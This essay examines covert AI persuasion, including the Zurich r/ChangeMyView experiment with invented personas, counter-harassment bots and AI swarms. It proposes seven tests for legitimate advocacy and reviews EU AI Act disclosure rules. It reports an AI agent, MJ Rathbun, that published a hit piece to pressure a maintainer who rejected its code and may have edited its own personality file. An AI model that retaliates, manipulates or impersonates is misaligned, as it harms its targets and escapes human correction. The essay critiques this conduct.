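These drops are weaker evidence than Munger's because the researchers didn't assign people to groups at random. The comparison group came from other communities and was less aggressive to begin with. The bot also stepped in just after an attack, when people may have been unusually angry and likely to calm down anyway. Four of the seven authors worked for Samurai Labs, the company whose software both found the attacks and measured the improvement.

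The three types of reply didn't differ reliably in their effect. An appeal to respect depends less on who makes it than a peer's disapproval does, so a bot that said it was a bot might have done as well with that message. The experiment didn't test a bot that disclosed this.

### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, even partly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies in these debates. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 such replies. The university said the wider project concerned AI's potential to reduce political polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers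 used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

According to the researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, another model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay to seem human. For some posts, a model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For others, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

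Replies that used the guessed traits earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies written without them, so profiling people added little or nothing. Replies from the model trained on past successes earned one 9% of the time, and the human baseline was about 3%.

Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. Deletions could matter a lot, since the researchers replied to 1,061 posts but had only 478 left after excluding deleted ones. If authors who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high. But even if none of the deleted posts would have earned a delta, the overall rate would still be about 7%, more than twice the human baseline. It is less clear how much a delta means, because someone may award one for a good point and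 still hold the same view a week later.

The accounts also used false identities. The community's volunteer moderators gave examples in *META*, their announcement of the experiment (CMV Mod Team, 2025). One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor and another a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The draft doesn't separate these comments from the rest, so it provides no evidence that the lies made the replies more persuasive.

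The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the community in April. The moderators also filed an ethics complaint, objecting that the researchers had not asked permission and had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. They wanted a public apology, stricter oversight and no publication. The university's ethics commission replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that it would coordinate with communities before such experiments in future. But the university also said that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were too small to justify suppressing it.

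The committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in advance and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

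### What would a label cost?

The best argument for covert work is that it can protect people outside the conversation. The targets of racist abuse never agreed to receive it, and the deception does the abuser little harm. If labeling Munger's most successful bots "automated account" had halved their effect, 50 harassers would have posted about 93 more slurs in a month.

It is uncertain whether a label would reduce a bot's effect that much. Munger assumed that men who suspected an account was a bot would respond less, but he didn't test this, and only three accused his accounts of being bots. Axios' *Fighting hate with AI-powered retorts* (2019) suggested that automated replies might backfire if trolls knew where they came from. William Wang, a computer scientist who worked on such replies, nevertheless expected bots would have to identify themselves at the start.

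Policy arguments written by an AI seem to lose little persuasiveness when readers are told that an AI wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect, although almost everyone who saw a label believed it.

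Labeling an agent as an AI would probably reduce its influence more when that influence depends on who disapproves. A man may care what another man with 500 followers thinks of him but not what a program thinks. Any influence the label removed would then have come from his false belief about who was talking to him. So where secrecy helps most, most of the persuasion is also likely to come from the deception.

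A reader might also dismiss a sound argument merely because an AI wrote it, in which case labeling it as AI-written would make the reader's reasoning worse. But an operator facing this problem can find a real person who agrees with the argument and is willing to post it, rather than invent one.

### What the targets agreed to

New York University's ethics board approved Munger's experiment even though his subjects hadn't consented. He explains that a rebuke fell within the "normal expectations" of using Twitter. This is a good defence of the rebuke, since someone who abuses a stranger in public can expect a reply and nobody needs his permission to give one, but it is a poor defence of the invented race and the purchased followers. Munger also didn't tell his subjects the truth afterwards, because he didn't want to identify himself to known harassers.

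People on r/ChangeMyView do ask for arguments against their views, as the Zurich researchers argued, but they ask under rules that forbid undisclosed AI. The moderators say they would have refused permission, but expecting a refusal is a bad reason not to ask. They do not refuse all research, though. One moderator said in Retraction Watch's article *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the community was happy to help researchers who approached it beforehand.

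Consent also doesn't have to spoil an experiment. A community could agree that some accounts will be bots for a month without being told which ones, much as employees may know that their company sends fake phishing emails. If members would reject even that, the researchers have learned an important limit on what the community accepts.

### Good intentions and mistakes

People who work covertly for a good cause can be wrong about the cause, the method or the individual case. In a validation test, Samurai Labs' software was right in over 93% of the cases it flagged as personal attacks. At that rate, fewer than seven in every hundred rebukes would go to someone who hadn't attacked anyone. A user who knows that software misread his joke can complain to its operator, but if he thinks another user scolded him, he has no reason to look for an operator.

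The method may not work elsewhere, either. Lee (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, describes research that found polite replies largely ineffective at reducing people's engagement with hate-focused communities. Bilewicz and colleagues instead measured the share of comments that were attacks, so the findings don't contradict each other. But they give little support for deceiving people on the grounds that it will certainly do good.

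In Zurich, a researcher checked every comment for harm or ethical problems before posting it, and comments from the invented rape survivor still got through. The researchers also misled their own AI. According to 404 Media, they told it in the prompt for guessing people's traits that the users had given informed consent and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. A model willing to work covertly for good ends has to rely on its operator's account of the situation, which can be false, as it was here.

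### Imitation and lost trust

Covert work for good causes also helps sustain the market that dishonest campaigns depend on, where private sellers offer followers, accounts and similar services. Munger bought followers, and Bilewicz and colleagues bought an account. Schroeder and colleagues want governments and platforms to disrupt this market. A few researchers add very little to it, but it would be much harder to shut down if charities and health agencies were regular customers.

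Other people can copy both the method and the purchases. A blower company could use a bought account, some chat about octopuses and a short delay before each reply just as effectively as an anti-bullying campaign could. The r/ChangeMyView moderators opposed publication partly because they feared it would encourage more researchers to experiment on communities without permission.

Communities can lose trust even if the covert accounts never say anything hateful. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. The loss may be worst for the people the bots imitated. After the experiment, a male rape survivor who describes what happened to him has to expect that some readers will suspect a bot wrote it.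 The Coalition for Independent Technology Research also counts the impersonated groups among those harmed, in a statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*.

Operators can't count on keeping their AI agents secret, which weakens the possible defense that covert work damages trust only if it is discovered. The Zurich draft reports that users never raised concerns that the comments were AI-generated, yet Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. Academics also have to reveal a covert experiment for anyone to learn from it.

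These objections apply to covert persuasion, not to every disguise. An AI that poses as a confused pensioner to waste a phone scammer's time protects potential victims, much as people who lied to slave catchers protected fugitives. Its disguise doesn't mislead the public about what other people think.

### Could a friendly swarm fight a hostile one?

Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why AI swarms that promote honesty and civility would be at a disadvantage if they were used to counter hostile swarms. Online platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage, fear or group loyalty, and these spread more easily than careful posts. People with good aims are also bound by ethical limits on deception, impersonation and emotional exploitation, the tactics that make hostile swarms effective.

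Platforms could weaken the first disadvantage by changing what they promote. The second would remain, because defenders who gave up those limits would be doing what they were supposed to stop.

Even a friendly swarm that matched its opponent post for post would leave the public worse informed. Suppose the leaf-blower forum's moderators answer the company's fifty personas with fifty invented residents who defend petrol blowers. The forum now has 250 accounts, 100 of them fake. It is now even harder to find out what the 150 real residents think, though the debate may look balanced.

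Schroeder and colleagues do allow for labelled defensive agents, though they call this perhaps the most perilous of their countermeasures because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or help incumbents. They set several conditions:

- Independent overseers supervise the agents.
- The criteria for calling a campaign manipulative are public, and outsiders can audit them.
- Everything the agents post carries a clear label and watermark showing its source.
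- The agents act only where someone has detected and verified manipulation.
- They post sparingly, so that they don't drown out people.

The requirement to verify manipulation first seems to conflict with the same paper's suggestion that defensive agents could prepare communities before a campaign takes hold. One way to reconcile them is to limit early messages to general warnings about known tricks. An agent on the forum could explain in advance how a company might fake a crowd, then name the fifty accounts once the moderators had proof. It could do both without taking a side on leaf blowers.

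### Working in the open

Researchers have several ways to study or use persuasive AI without deceiving a community. The r/ChangeMyView moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the community's debates, without posting there. This method can compare AI arguments with human ones, but it can't show how people behave when they think they are among peers.

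AI agents that disclose what they are can also change minds when people agree to talk to them. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with an AI that responded to the evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so secrecy isn't always necessary to change even stubborn beliefs.

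Changing abusive behaviour this way may be harder. In a recent field experiment involving 893 people, researchers worked with seven large Reddit communities to invite users who had posted toxic comments to talk with AI chatbots. Many took part in good faith, and some expressed remorse, but their behaviour over the next month didn't differ significantly from that of a control group. This result is disappointing for open methods, but it isn't evidence that a covert bot would have done better with the same people.

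Software can also intervene before anyone is hurt. In a study by the comment platform OpenWeb, nearly 30% of users changed a potentially offensive comment after an algorithm warned them, according to Inquirer's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?*. Some may only have reworded an insult to get past the filter. The Decoder describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people with different views on gun control chatted while a language model suggested kinder ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved but political views didn't change, which is an advantage if the aim is a norm of civility.

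An AI can also help people think about a moral question without arguing for an answer. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe a proposal by Lara and Deckers for a "Socratic" assistant. It would supply evidence for different positions, clarify concepts, check the logic of arguments and make users aware of their own limitations. If Ben asked whether he should give up his leaf blower, the assistant might ask how he weighs the half-hour it saves him against his neighbour's sleep, and whether he would accept the same noise from her.

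Questions can still steer people. An assistant that always asks about sleep and never about a gardener's wages will tend to lead users towards raking, even if it never recommends raking. Ben can notice this more easily if he knows an AI chose the questions, and he can ask it for the other side. But if half the town uses the same assistant, a slight bias in its questions could produce the shared drift of Case E, with every user convinced they had worked out the answer themselves.

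## Which tests separate legitimate advocacy by AI agents from manipulation?

A town whose assistants all lean one way can end up with the same mistaken picture of local opinion as a town full of invented neighbours. Moderators who treated the two alike would either excuse the blower company or punish residents who had done nothing wrong. They need questions that they can ask about any campaign, and the arguments so far suggest seven:

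1. **True identity:** is it clear that an AI is speaking?
2. **Known principal:** can readers tell whom it speaks for?
3. **Honest numbers:** do the accounts give a true picture of how many people hold the view?
4. **Open reasons:** can listeners examine what is supposed to persuade them, and reject it?
5. **No use of personal weaknesses:** does the campaign avoid pressing on the points where a particular person can't resist?
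6. **Room to answer:** can opponents reply, and can people change their minds back?
7. **Answerability:** does someone answer for what the agent does?

A single test wouldn't be enough, because a missing label, a fake crowd and a cruel private message need different responses. Klenk sees the need for separate responses as a drawback of definitions of manipulation that list several criteria, but for moderators it is more of an advantage.

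### Who is speaking

Readers assume a person is writing unless something indicates otherwise, so an unlabelled agent misleads them even if it never claims to be human. A test for true identity catches both the company's personas and the Zurich researchers' accounts. It does little harm to vulnerable people, because an agent can say that it is an AI without saying whose it is.

But a labelled agent can still behave badly. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts how the agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice. The account identified itself as an AI agent, so it passed the test of disclosing its identity, but it still tried to shame Shambaugh into accepting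 its code.

People can also pose as AI agents, as some did on Moltbook, which 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* recalls. Someone who wants to attack a neighbour could write the attack himself and blame a runaway agent. Shambaugh puts the chance that a person was pretending to be MJ Rathbun at 5%. Outsiders can see whether an account has an AI label, but they can't tell whether the label is true or whether an unlabelled account belongs to a person.

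Knowing the principal is less straightforward, because some people have good reason to withhold their names. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Ohio, and the state fined her $100 because some of them didn't carry her name. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that Ohio's ban on anonymous political leaflets was unconstitutional. According to *McIntyre v. Ohio*, a summary by the US Federal Election Commission, the Court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". It also reasoned that the name of a private citizen whom the reader doesn't know doesn't help the reader judge the worth of her message.

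Readers learn more from "a company that sells battery blowers" than from an unfamiliar name. The Court distinguished Ohio's ban from rules that make campaigns report their spending, which it had treated as much less intrusive. A sensible label might therefore read "AI agent for a resident, name known to the moderators". Withholding a name only raises suspicion, but naming a false principal should disqualify a campaign. Outsiders will sometimes fail to spot a false principal. The Russian-run think tank in Latin America had a named director and local employees, so a reader who looked for a principal would have found one that seemed real.

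### How many people agree

*Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026), which tests AI agents on invented civic disputes, includes a checklist for telling advocacy from manipulation. The agent checks whether a request calls for deception, coercion, strategic omission or false consensus. False consensus should be checked separately because social norms rest on what people believe about one another. A campaign against leaf blowers can make true claims about them and still mislead people about how many neighbours object.

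McIntyre is an awkward case here too. According to FIRE's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, she signed some of her leaflets "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she had produced them herself. The plural overstates how many people were behind them, but it would be absurd to treat her like the blower company, because a plural signature on one leaflet hardly changes anyone's estimate of local opinion. Moderators could instead ask whether readers would greatly revise their estimate on learning the truth. Forum readers would go from thinking that a quarter of the accounts belonged to objectors to knowing of no objectors.

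Moderators can check whether the 50 accounts belong to real people, without exposing anyone in public, by privately contacting ten chosen at random. If half of the 50 were invented, the chance of picking ten real people would be about 1 in 3,000. If only five were invented, the moderators would miss all five about 31% of the time. This check works only if people have to reply to keep posting, since voluntary replies can be as scarce as they were in California. It also can't show whether 50 real people all relied on one source.

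An AI assistant can pressure someone even with honest numbers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support users' control over their own lives, takes points off an assistant that steers a user away from a stated value by saying it is unpopular, or that offers counterarguments the user didn't ask for. A public advocate can hardly avoid either, since the town's dispute is about what neighbours disapprove of. But if Ben asks his assistant which blower to buy, he hasn't joined the debate, and the assistant shouldn't use his question to campaign.

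### How the campaign persuades

Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrast manipulation with persuasion through reasons that listeners can assess. Requiring agents to give such reasons openly catches invented decibel figures and claims that nobody can trace. *Capability Is Not Propensity* offers a usable model of strong advocacy, a two-minute statement that is persuasive, based on evidence and open about the best legitimate concern on another side. Under this model, an agent arguing against petrol blowers would have to mention the burden that raking puts on the gardener.

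An outsider can check a post's claims and whether it mentions the gardener, but can't see which other versions the campaign tried or whether it chose this one because it was informative or because it got the most signatures.

An AI agent can give reasons that are each open to examination and still overwhelm the listener with the number of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders comes from how much information it delivers in each conversation. If an agent gives a listener thirty facts in ten minutes and each takes five minutes to check, the listener would need two and a half hours to check them all and will probably check none.

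The standard also fails if it accepts only arguments, because it would then exclude the suffragettes who broke windows. A campaign should therefore be disqualified if it gives false reasons, but if it gives reasons with little substance, readers should just be more careful.

A campaign can exploit people's weaknesses even when everything it says is true. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could choose whichever appeal is most likely to overcome that person's resistance. Tailoring a message isn't wrong in itself. An agent that tells a mother about fumes at the school and a gardener about the fumes he breathes gives each of them a reason that applies to them. But playing on Ben's loneliness gives him no reason to think differently about his blower.

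MJ Rathbun did some of both. *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), a post about the episode from the agent's account, complained that Shambaugh had rejected the agent's 36% speed improvement but had got his own 25% improvement accepted. This was at least relevant to whether he was applying his standards evenly. The post also attributed his decision to ego and insecurity, which was no reason to accept the code.

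Exploiting a person's weakness should disqualify a campaign even if it doesn't work. In the Zurich experiment, guessing people's traits added little or nothing to persuasion, but that doesn't excuse an agent that seeks out a lonely man to exploit his loneliness. Such exploitation is also the hardest failure for outsiders to detect, because the worst messages would be private. The standard also misses cruder methods, such as appeals to a fear that nearly everyone has, because they aren't aimed at anyone in particular.

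### What happens afterwards

Some campaigns win because their opponents leave the debate. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms of AI agents could harass politicians, journalists and dissidents with abuse that looks spontaneous, and that the targets may withdraw from public life before anyone establishes who was behind it. A campaign that drives out its critics should not count as legitimate advocacy, whatever its arguments, and outsiders can at least check whether the critics are still posting.

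Deciding how quickly a campaign may change minds is harder. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", a limit on how far and how fast an AI system may shift people's preferences. The proposal compares the preferences people would be expected to have with the system to those they would have under a baseline, such as a human tutor in education. It caps how much the two may diverge in a single step and in total over a period.

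One possible test caps how far agents may shift public opinion. Suppose disapproval of petrol blowers would have risen from 20% to 24% in a year without agents, but rises to 44% with them. The agents' influence is 20 percentage points, which a cap of ten would rule out. But nobody in a real town can observe the 24%. The cap also doesn't distinguish sound arguments from manipulation. Opinion ought to move quickly if someone proves that fumes are reaching the classrooms, so a fast change is little more than a reason to look closer.

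What people think of the change afterwards may be more informative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI for signs that they have weakened people's control over their own judgments. Under its criteria, a user who reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her values has undergone genuine moral learning, not distortion, even if her position has changed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates changes that people would endorse after reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation.

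The weakness of this approach is that people reflect using the beliefs they have, including false ones. A resident who still thinks that fifty neighbours object may reflect carefully and endorse her new view because of that belief. Her endorsement is better evidence if she maintains it after learning how the campaign worked, which researchers could check with a survey.

Room to reverse a change means that someone can reopen the argument and get a hearing. It can't mean that reversal is easy, because nobody should want abolition to be easy to undo, and in the toy model a new convention, once established, resists change just as the old one did.

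Answerability matters because an agent doesn't mind what people think of it. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously, said they had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, and didn't explain why it had kept running for six days after the article. Shambaugh had told the agent that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. That principle is fair, but for days he had no one to hold responsible. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports his wider concern that such agents separate actions from their consequences.

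Leibo and colleagues suggest making the agent itself "addressable", so that people can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when its owners are abroad and won't appear. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds. This might work for damages, but neighbours enforce norms mostly by disapproving, and disapproval doesn't influence an agent. On a forum, it seems better to require a person to answer for the agent.

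Of these tests, outsiders can most easily check whether anyone is responsible for the agent, by complaining and seeing whether anyone stops it. The result proves little about honesty, since a company with a complaints department can still deceive people, and an agent that nobody owns could be completely truthful. Moderators still have good reason to exclude the ownerless agent, because they couldn't correct it if it went wrong.

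### The five cases

Four of the seven tests seem necessary for any agent that speaks in public: true identity, honest numbers, no use of personal weaknesses, and answerability. The other three are partly matters of degree. Naming a false principal, giving false reasons or driving out opponents should disqualify a campaign, but an unnamed principal, weak arguments or a sudden change in opinion should only raise suspicion.

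| | A: residents organise openly | B: company runs personas | C: group runs one labelled agent | D: residents send labelled agents | E: assistants drift to one view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True identity | Passes, no AI speaks | Fails | Passes | Passes | Unclear, people post what AI helped write |
| Known principal | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes if each agent has a real resident | Passes, though the model's influence is hidden |
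| Honest numbers | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes if residents hold the views | 50 people, far fewer separate judgments |
| Open reasons | Depends on the posts | Claims may pass, invented witnesses fail | Depends on its instructions | Depends on the posts | Mostly passes |
| No use of weaknesses | Depends on conduct | Depends on conduct | Depends on conduct | Depends on conduct | Probably passes |
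| Room to answer | Passes | Weak, since the neighbours don't exist | Passes at a modest volume | At risk from flooding | Weak, since nobody knows of the drift |
| Answerability | Each resident | Nobody, until exposure | The group | Each resident | Residents for posts, nobody for the drift |
| Verdict | Legitimate | Manipulation | Legitimate if its instructions are | Legitimate within limits | Misleading, but not manipulation |

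The verdict on A isn't a blank cheque. If the residents began spreading rumours about Ben's marriage, signing their names wouldn't save them.

### When honest agents flood the forum

There is a good argument for Case D. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that agents familiar with their users' preferences could attend public deliberations for people who lack the capacity to deal with them on their own. This would give a say to the nurse who sleeps through the town meeting.

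Agents can crowd out other posters even if every post is honest and labeled. Suppose the 150 other residents each write two posts a week, or about 43 a day between them. If each of the 50 agents writes 40 posts a day, the agents produce 2,000 a day, so about 98% of the forum's posts come from a quarter of its accounts. In a small real example, the developer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that agents from a project called AI Village spammed prominent open-source programmers with "acts of kindness" that wasted their time, even though the source was known.

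Flooding could also hurt the people the agents are meant to help. Schroeder and colleagues expect that when AI posts fill a feed, users and ranking systems may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, none of which a nurse has. Limiting each resident to two posts a week, whether she or her agent writes them, would bring the agents' share back to 25%.

Agents that keep to a posting limit may still be replacing the residents rather than speaking for them. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI to make it easier for people to take part without substituting machine judgment for human choice. They contrast this with liquid democracy, in which people delegate their votes. By their standard, an agent that translates the nurse's complaint helps her take part, but one that answers new arguments for a month while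 she pays no attention is taking part in her place.

Another problem arises if the residents stop reading. Suppose Ben tells the nurse's agent that he has moved his blowing to the afternoon. If the agent thanks him and carries on campaigning, Ben has persuaded nobody, because the nurse, whose disapproval he cares about, never heard him. Room to answer therefore requires the agent to pass replies on to its principal. A moderator could check whether residents are still really taking part by asking a few of them what their agents had posted that week and what the other side had said.

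### When nobody deceives anyone

Case E is difficult for the opposite reason. The fifty residents are authentic, as platforms want their users to be, but their views aren't independent. If a platform removed them because a detector flagged their agreement, it would silence fifty people for using a popular product.

Labels would help a little. If every post were labeled with the assistant that helped write it, readers could treat agreement among posts with more caution. But readers couldn't tell from a label whether a resident had the assistant fix her spelling or took her whole opinion from it. They might discount both kinds of post, which would most hurt people who write poorly in the town's language.

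The company that makes the assistant is better placed to act because only it can see the pattern across many conversations. It could compare residents who used the usual version with residents who used a version checked for balance. This would provide the baseline needed to assess bounded influence, which a town can't observe. The company's response would also affect the verdict. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. If the company discovered that its assistant was turning people towards battery blowers and did nothing because a manufacturer was paying for advertisements, Case E would become much more like Case B.

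### Can an AI campaign on its own conviction?

In most of these cases, the agents speak for somebody. Suppose instead that the moderators use an agent to tidy up old threads, and it comes to believe that petrol blowers are wrong. It holds this view consistently, gives reasons for it, and begins to campaign without being asked.

One view is that only the merit of an agent's argument counts. MJ Rathbun wrote to Shambaugh, "Judge the code, not the coder." The US Supreme Court took a related position on corporate speech in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, holding that the value of speech in informing the public doesn't depend on its source. This view is partly right. If the agent measures fumes in a classroom and publishes its method, the reading is as good as one the nurse took and shouldn't be ignored.

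*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) starts from the speaker, using a conception of the person from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. On this conception, full members of society need two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life go well. Someone with both is a "self-authenticating" source of claims, meaning roughly that her claims count even if no one else vouches for them.

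Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires the ability to feel anything, so an AI could in principle have both, but they don't think current systems do. They think language models can analyse moral questions well but don't act on their answers consistently enough. They don't discuss who may campaign, but if they are right, the town doesn't have to take a present-day agent's disapproval of leaf blowers into account for its own sake.

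They also offer a way to examine whether a conviction is settled. On their reading of Rawls, a real commitment to justice, unlike strategic compliance, holds when it stops being convenient. Researchers can test this more directly in an AI than in a person, for example by comparing the choices it makes in the majority with those it makes in the minority, though a system that recognises the test may behave differently.

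MJ Rathbun shows why such testing would be needed. The file that set the agent's personality included "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down". The agent could edit the file, and its operator reported not knowing when the second line had appeared or changed. As with the agents on Moltbook, researchers would have to run copies without those lines to learn how much of the agent's firmness came from the file.

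Designing an agent never to give up its position makes it useful as part of a committed minority, but also counts against treating it as a person with convictions of its own. This is because Rawls's second moral power includes the capacity to revise one's view of the good.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because people who campaign to change a norm ask others both to consider arguments and to notice how many people disapprove. The merit view is right that a good argument is good whoever makes it. But when people judge how many others disapprove, it matters whether the speaker is someone whose disapproval counts. Ben should look at the agent's fume readings, but he has no reason to include the agent among the neighbours he is annoying.

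If an agent's conviction counted the way a neighbour's does, its operator could add a thousand equally convinced agents overnight by copying it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see the same difficulty with voting, since an AI that can split and merge may not contain a clear number of persons. They think artificial persons, if they ever exist, would have real claims on society but would need new principles, because those written for humans wouldn't fit.

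Even a good argument doesn't entitle its author to unlimited attention. MJ Rathbun took on a task labeled "good first issue", which projects commonly use for easy work that suits newcomers, and Shambaugh could reasonably care about more than the code's speed. The agent also broke its own rule by attacking his character, since a reviewer's ego has no bearing on whether code is fast.

So a settled conviction doesn't yet give an AI standing to campaign on its own behalf. It can say what it thinks when people ask, and it can argue openly for a principal who is accountable for it. This conclusion depends on what current systems are like, and evidence that a system had both moral powers would be a reason to reconsider it.

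### Do the tests favour those already in power?

Demands for identification burden a tenant who objects to her landlord's blower more than they burden a large company. The company has a press office, a registered name and staff to handle complaints, while the tenant has none of these and may lose her home if her landlord finds out who she is. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real-name rules can also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. For these reasons, a label has to reveal only that an AI is speaking, and the principal's name doesn't have to be public.

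Relaxing the other requirements wouldn't help the tenant much, because anyone can invent neighbours, but a company can afford to do it better and for longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the same two possibilities for persuasive AI in general. Cheap, skilled advocacy could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, or it could make powerful actors' heavy spending more effective. A rule that counts people rather than posts makes the first outcome more likely, because the tenant and the company's director then count once each.

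The objection applies more strongly to enforcement. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic political elites are among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and that governments could turn badly designed rules against their opponents. If the mayor sells petrol blowers and appoints the moderators, he or she could easily use a charge of "manipulation" to get rid of the residents in Case A. Independent moderators, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger but not eliminate it.

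The tests also favour existing norms, and better moderators can't correct that bias. Supporters of the old norm, that people may do as they like on their own lawns, don't need to campaign, so they pass every test by doing nothing. Petrol companies may have spent years encouraging that norm. Moderators can hold any new campaign in its defence to the same standard, but they can't apply the tests to past campaigns, so reformers will always have more to prove than supporters of the existing norm.

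### Do they ask more of AI than of human lobbyists?

Human lobbyists exaggerate, leave out inconvenient facts and set up front groups. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, and concludes that what matters is whether AI does better or worse than this baseline.

Comparing agents with lobbyists is useful for deciding whether AI advocacy as a whole would improve public debate, but not for judging a single campaign. If agents replaced lobbyists and misled people half as often, the town would be better informed. But a company that invents fifty neighbours has deceived the forum even if its rival invented a hundred. Most of the tests should apply to lobbyists too, especially since lobbyists often fail them.

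Labelling is an extra demand on AI, since nobody asks lobbyists to announce that they are human, but it lets readers know whether a speaker is human, which they already assume of a lobbyist. Readers also take a lobbyist's persistence as a sign of effort or conviction, and they would be misled if they read an agent's persistence the same way.

The size of the effect may justify some extra care as well. Five to ten months after the experiment, AI's influence on participants had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the expert humans' influence was not. AI's advantage was also much smaller by then, so how much that advantage matters outside the laboratory may depend on how often people talk to AI. A lobbyist gets at most a few minutes with a resident once a year, while the resident's AI assistant may talk to her every day.

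## What must AI agents that speak in public disclose by law?

Moderators can adopt such tests for their own forum, but only a law can impose them on everyone. Legislators have mostly focused on the first test, whether people can tell that an AI is speaking. The European Union's AI Act goes further than American law by also banning some manipulative uses of AI.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide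 turnover.

Suppose the town with the leaf-blower forum is in the EU. The company that runs the fifty personas deceives people on purpose, and some residents give up petrol blowers only because of the deception. It is harder to show that they suffer the kind of harm the Act covers. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on health and finances, but a resident who buys a battery blower she didn't need may be only a few hundred euros worse off. Misleading residents about what their neighbours think is the main thing wrong with the campaign, but it probably wouldn't count as harm under the Act.

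Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, again only where significant harm is likely. The vulnerability has to come from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, so the ban probably wouldn't cover an agent that exploited Ben's loneliness.

Older consumer law applies more directly to the company's conduct. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses from posing as consumers, whether or not they use AI. But a campaign group with nothing to sell could invent the same fifty neighbours without breaking that rule.

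### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the duties to disclose. Some apply to providers, who develop an AI system and offer it or put it into use under their own name. Others apply to deployers, who use a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to bots on social networks and to AI agents that can interact with people. The Commission wants the exception limited to cases where there is almost no doubt. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone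 asks.

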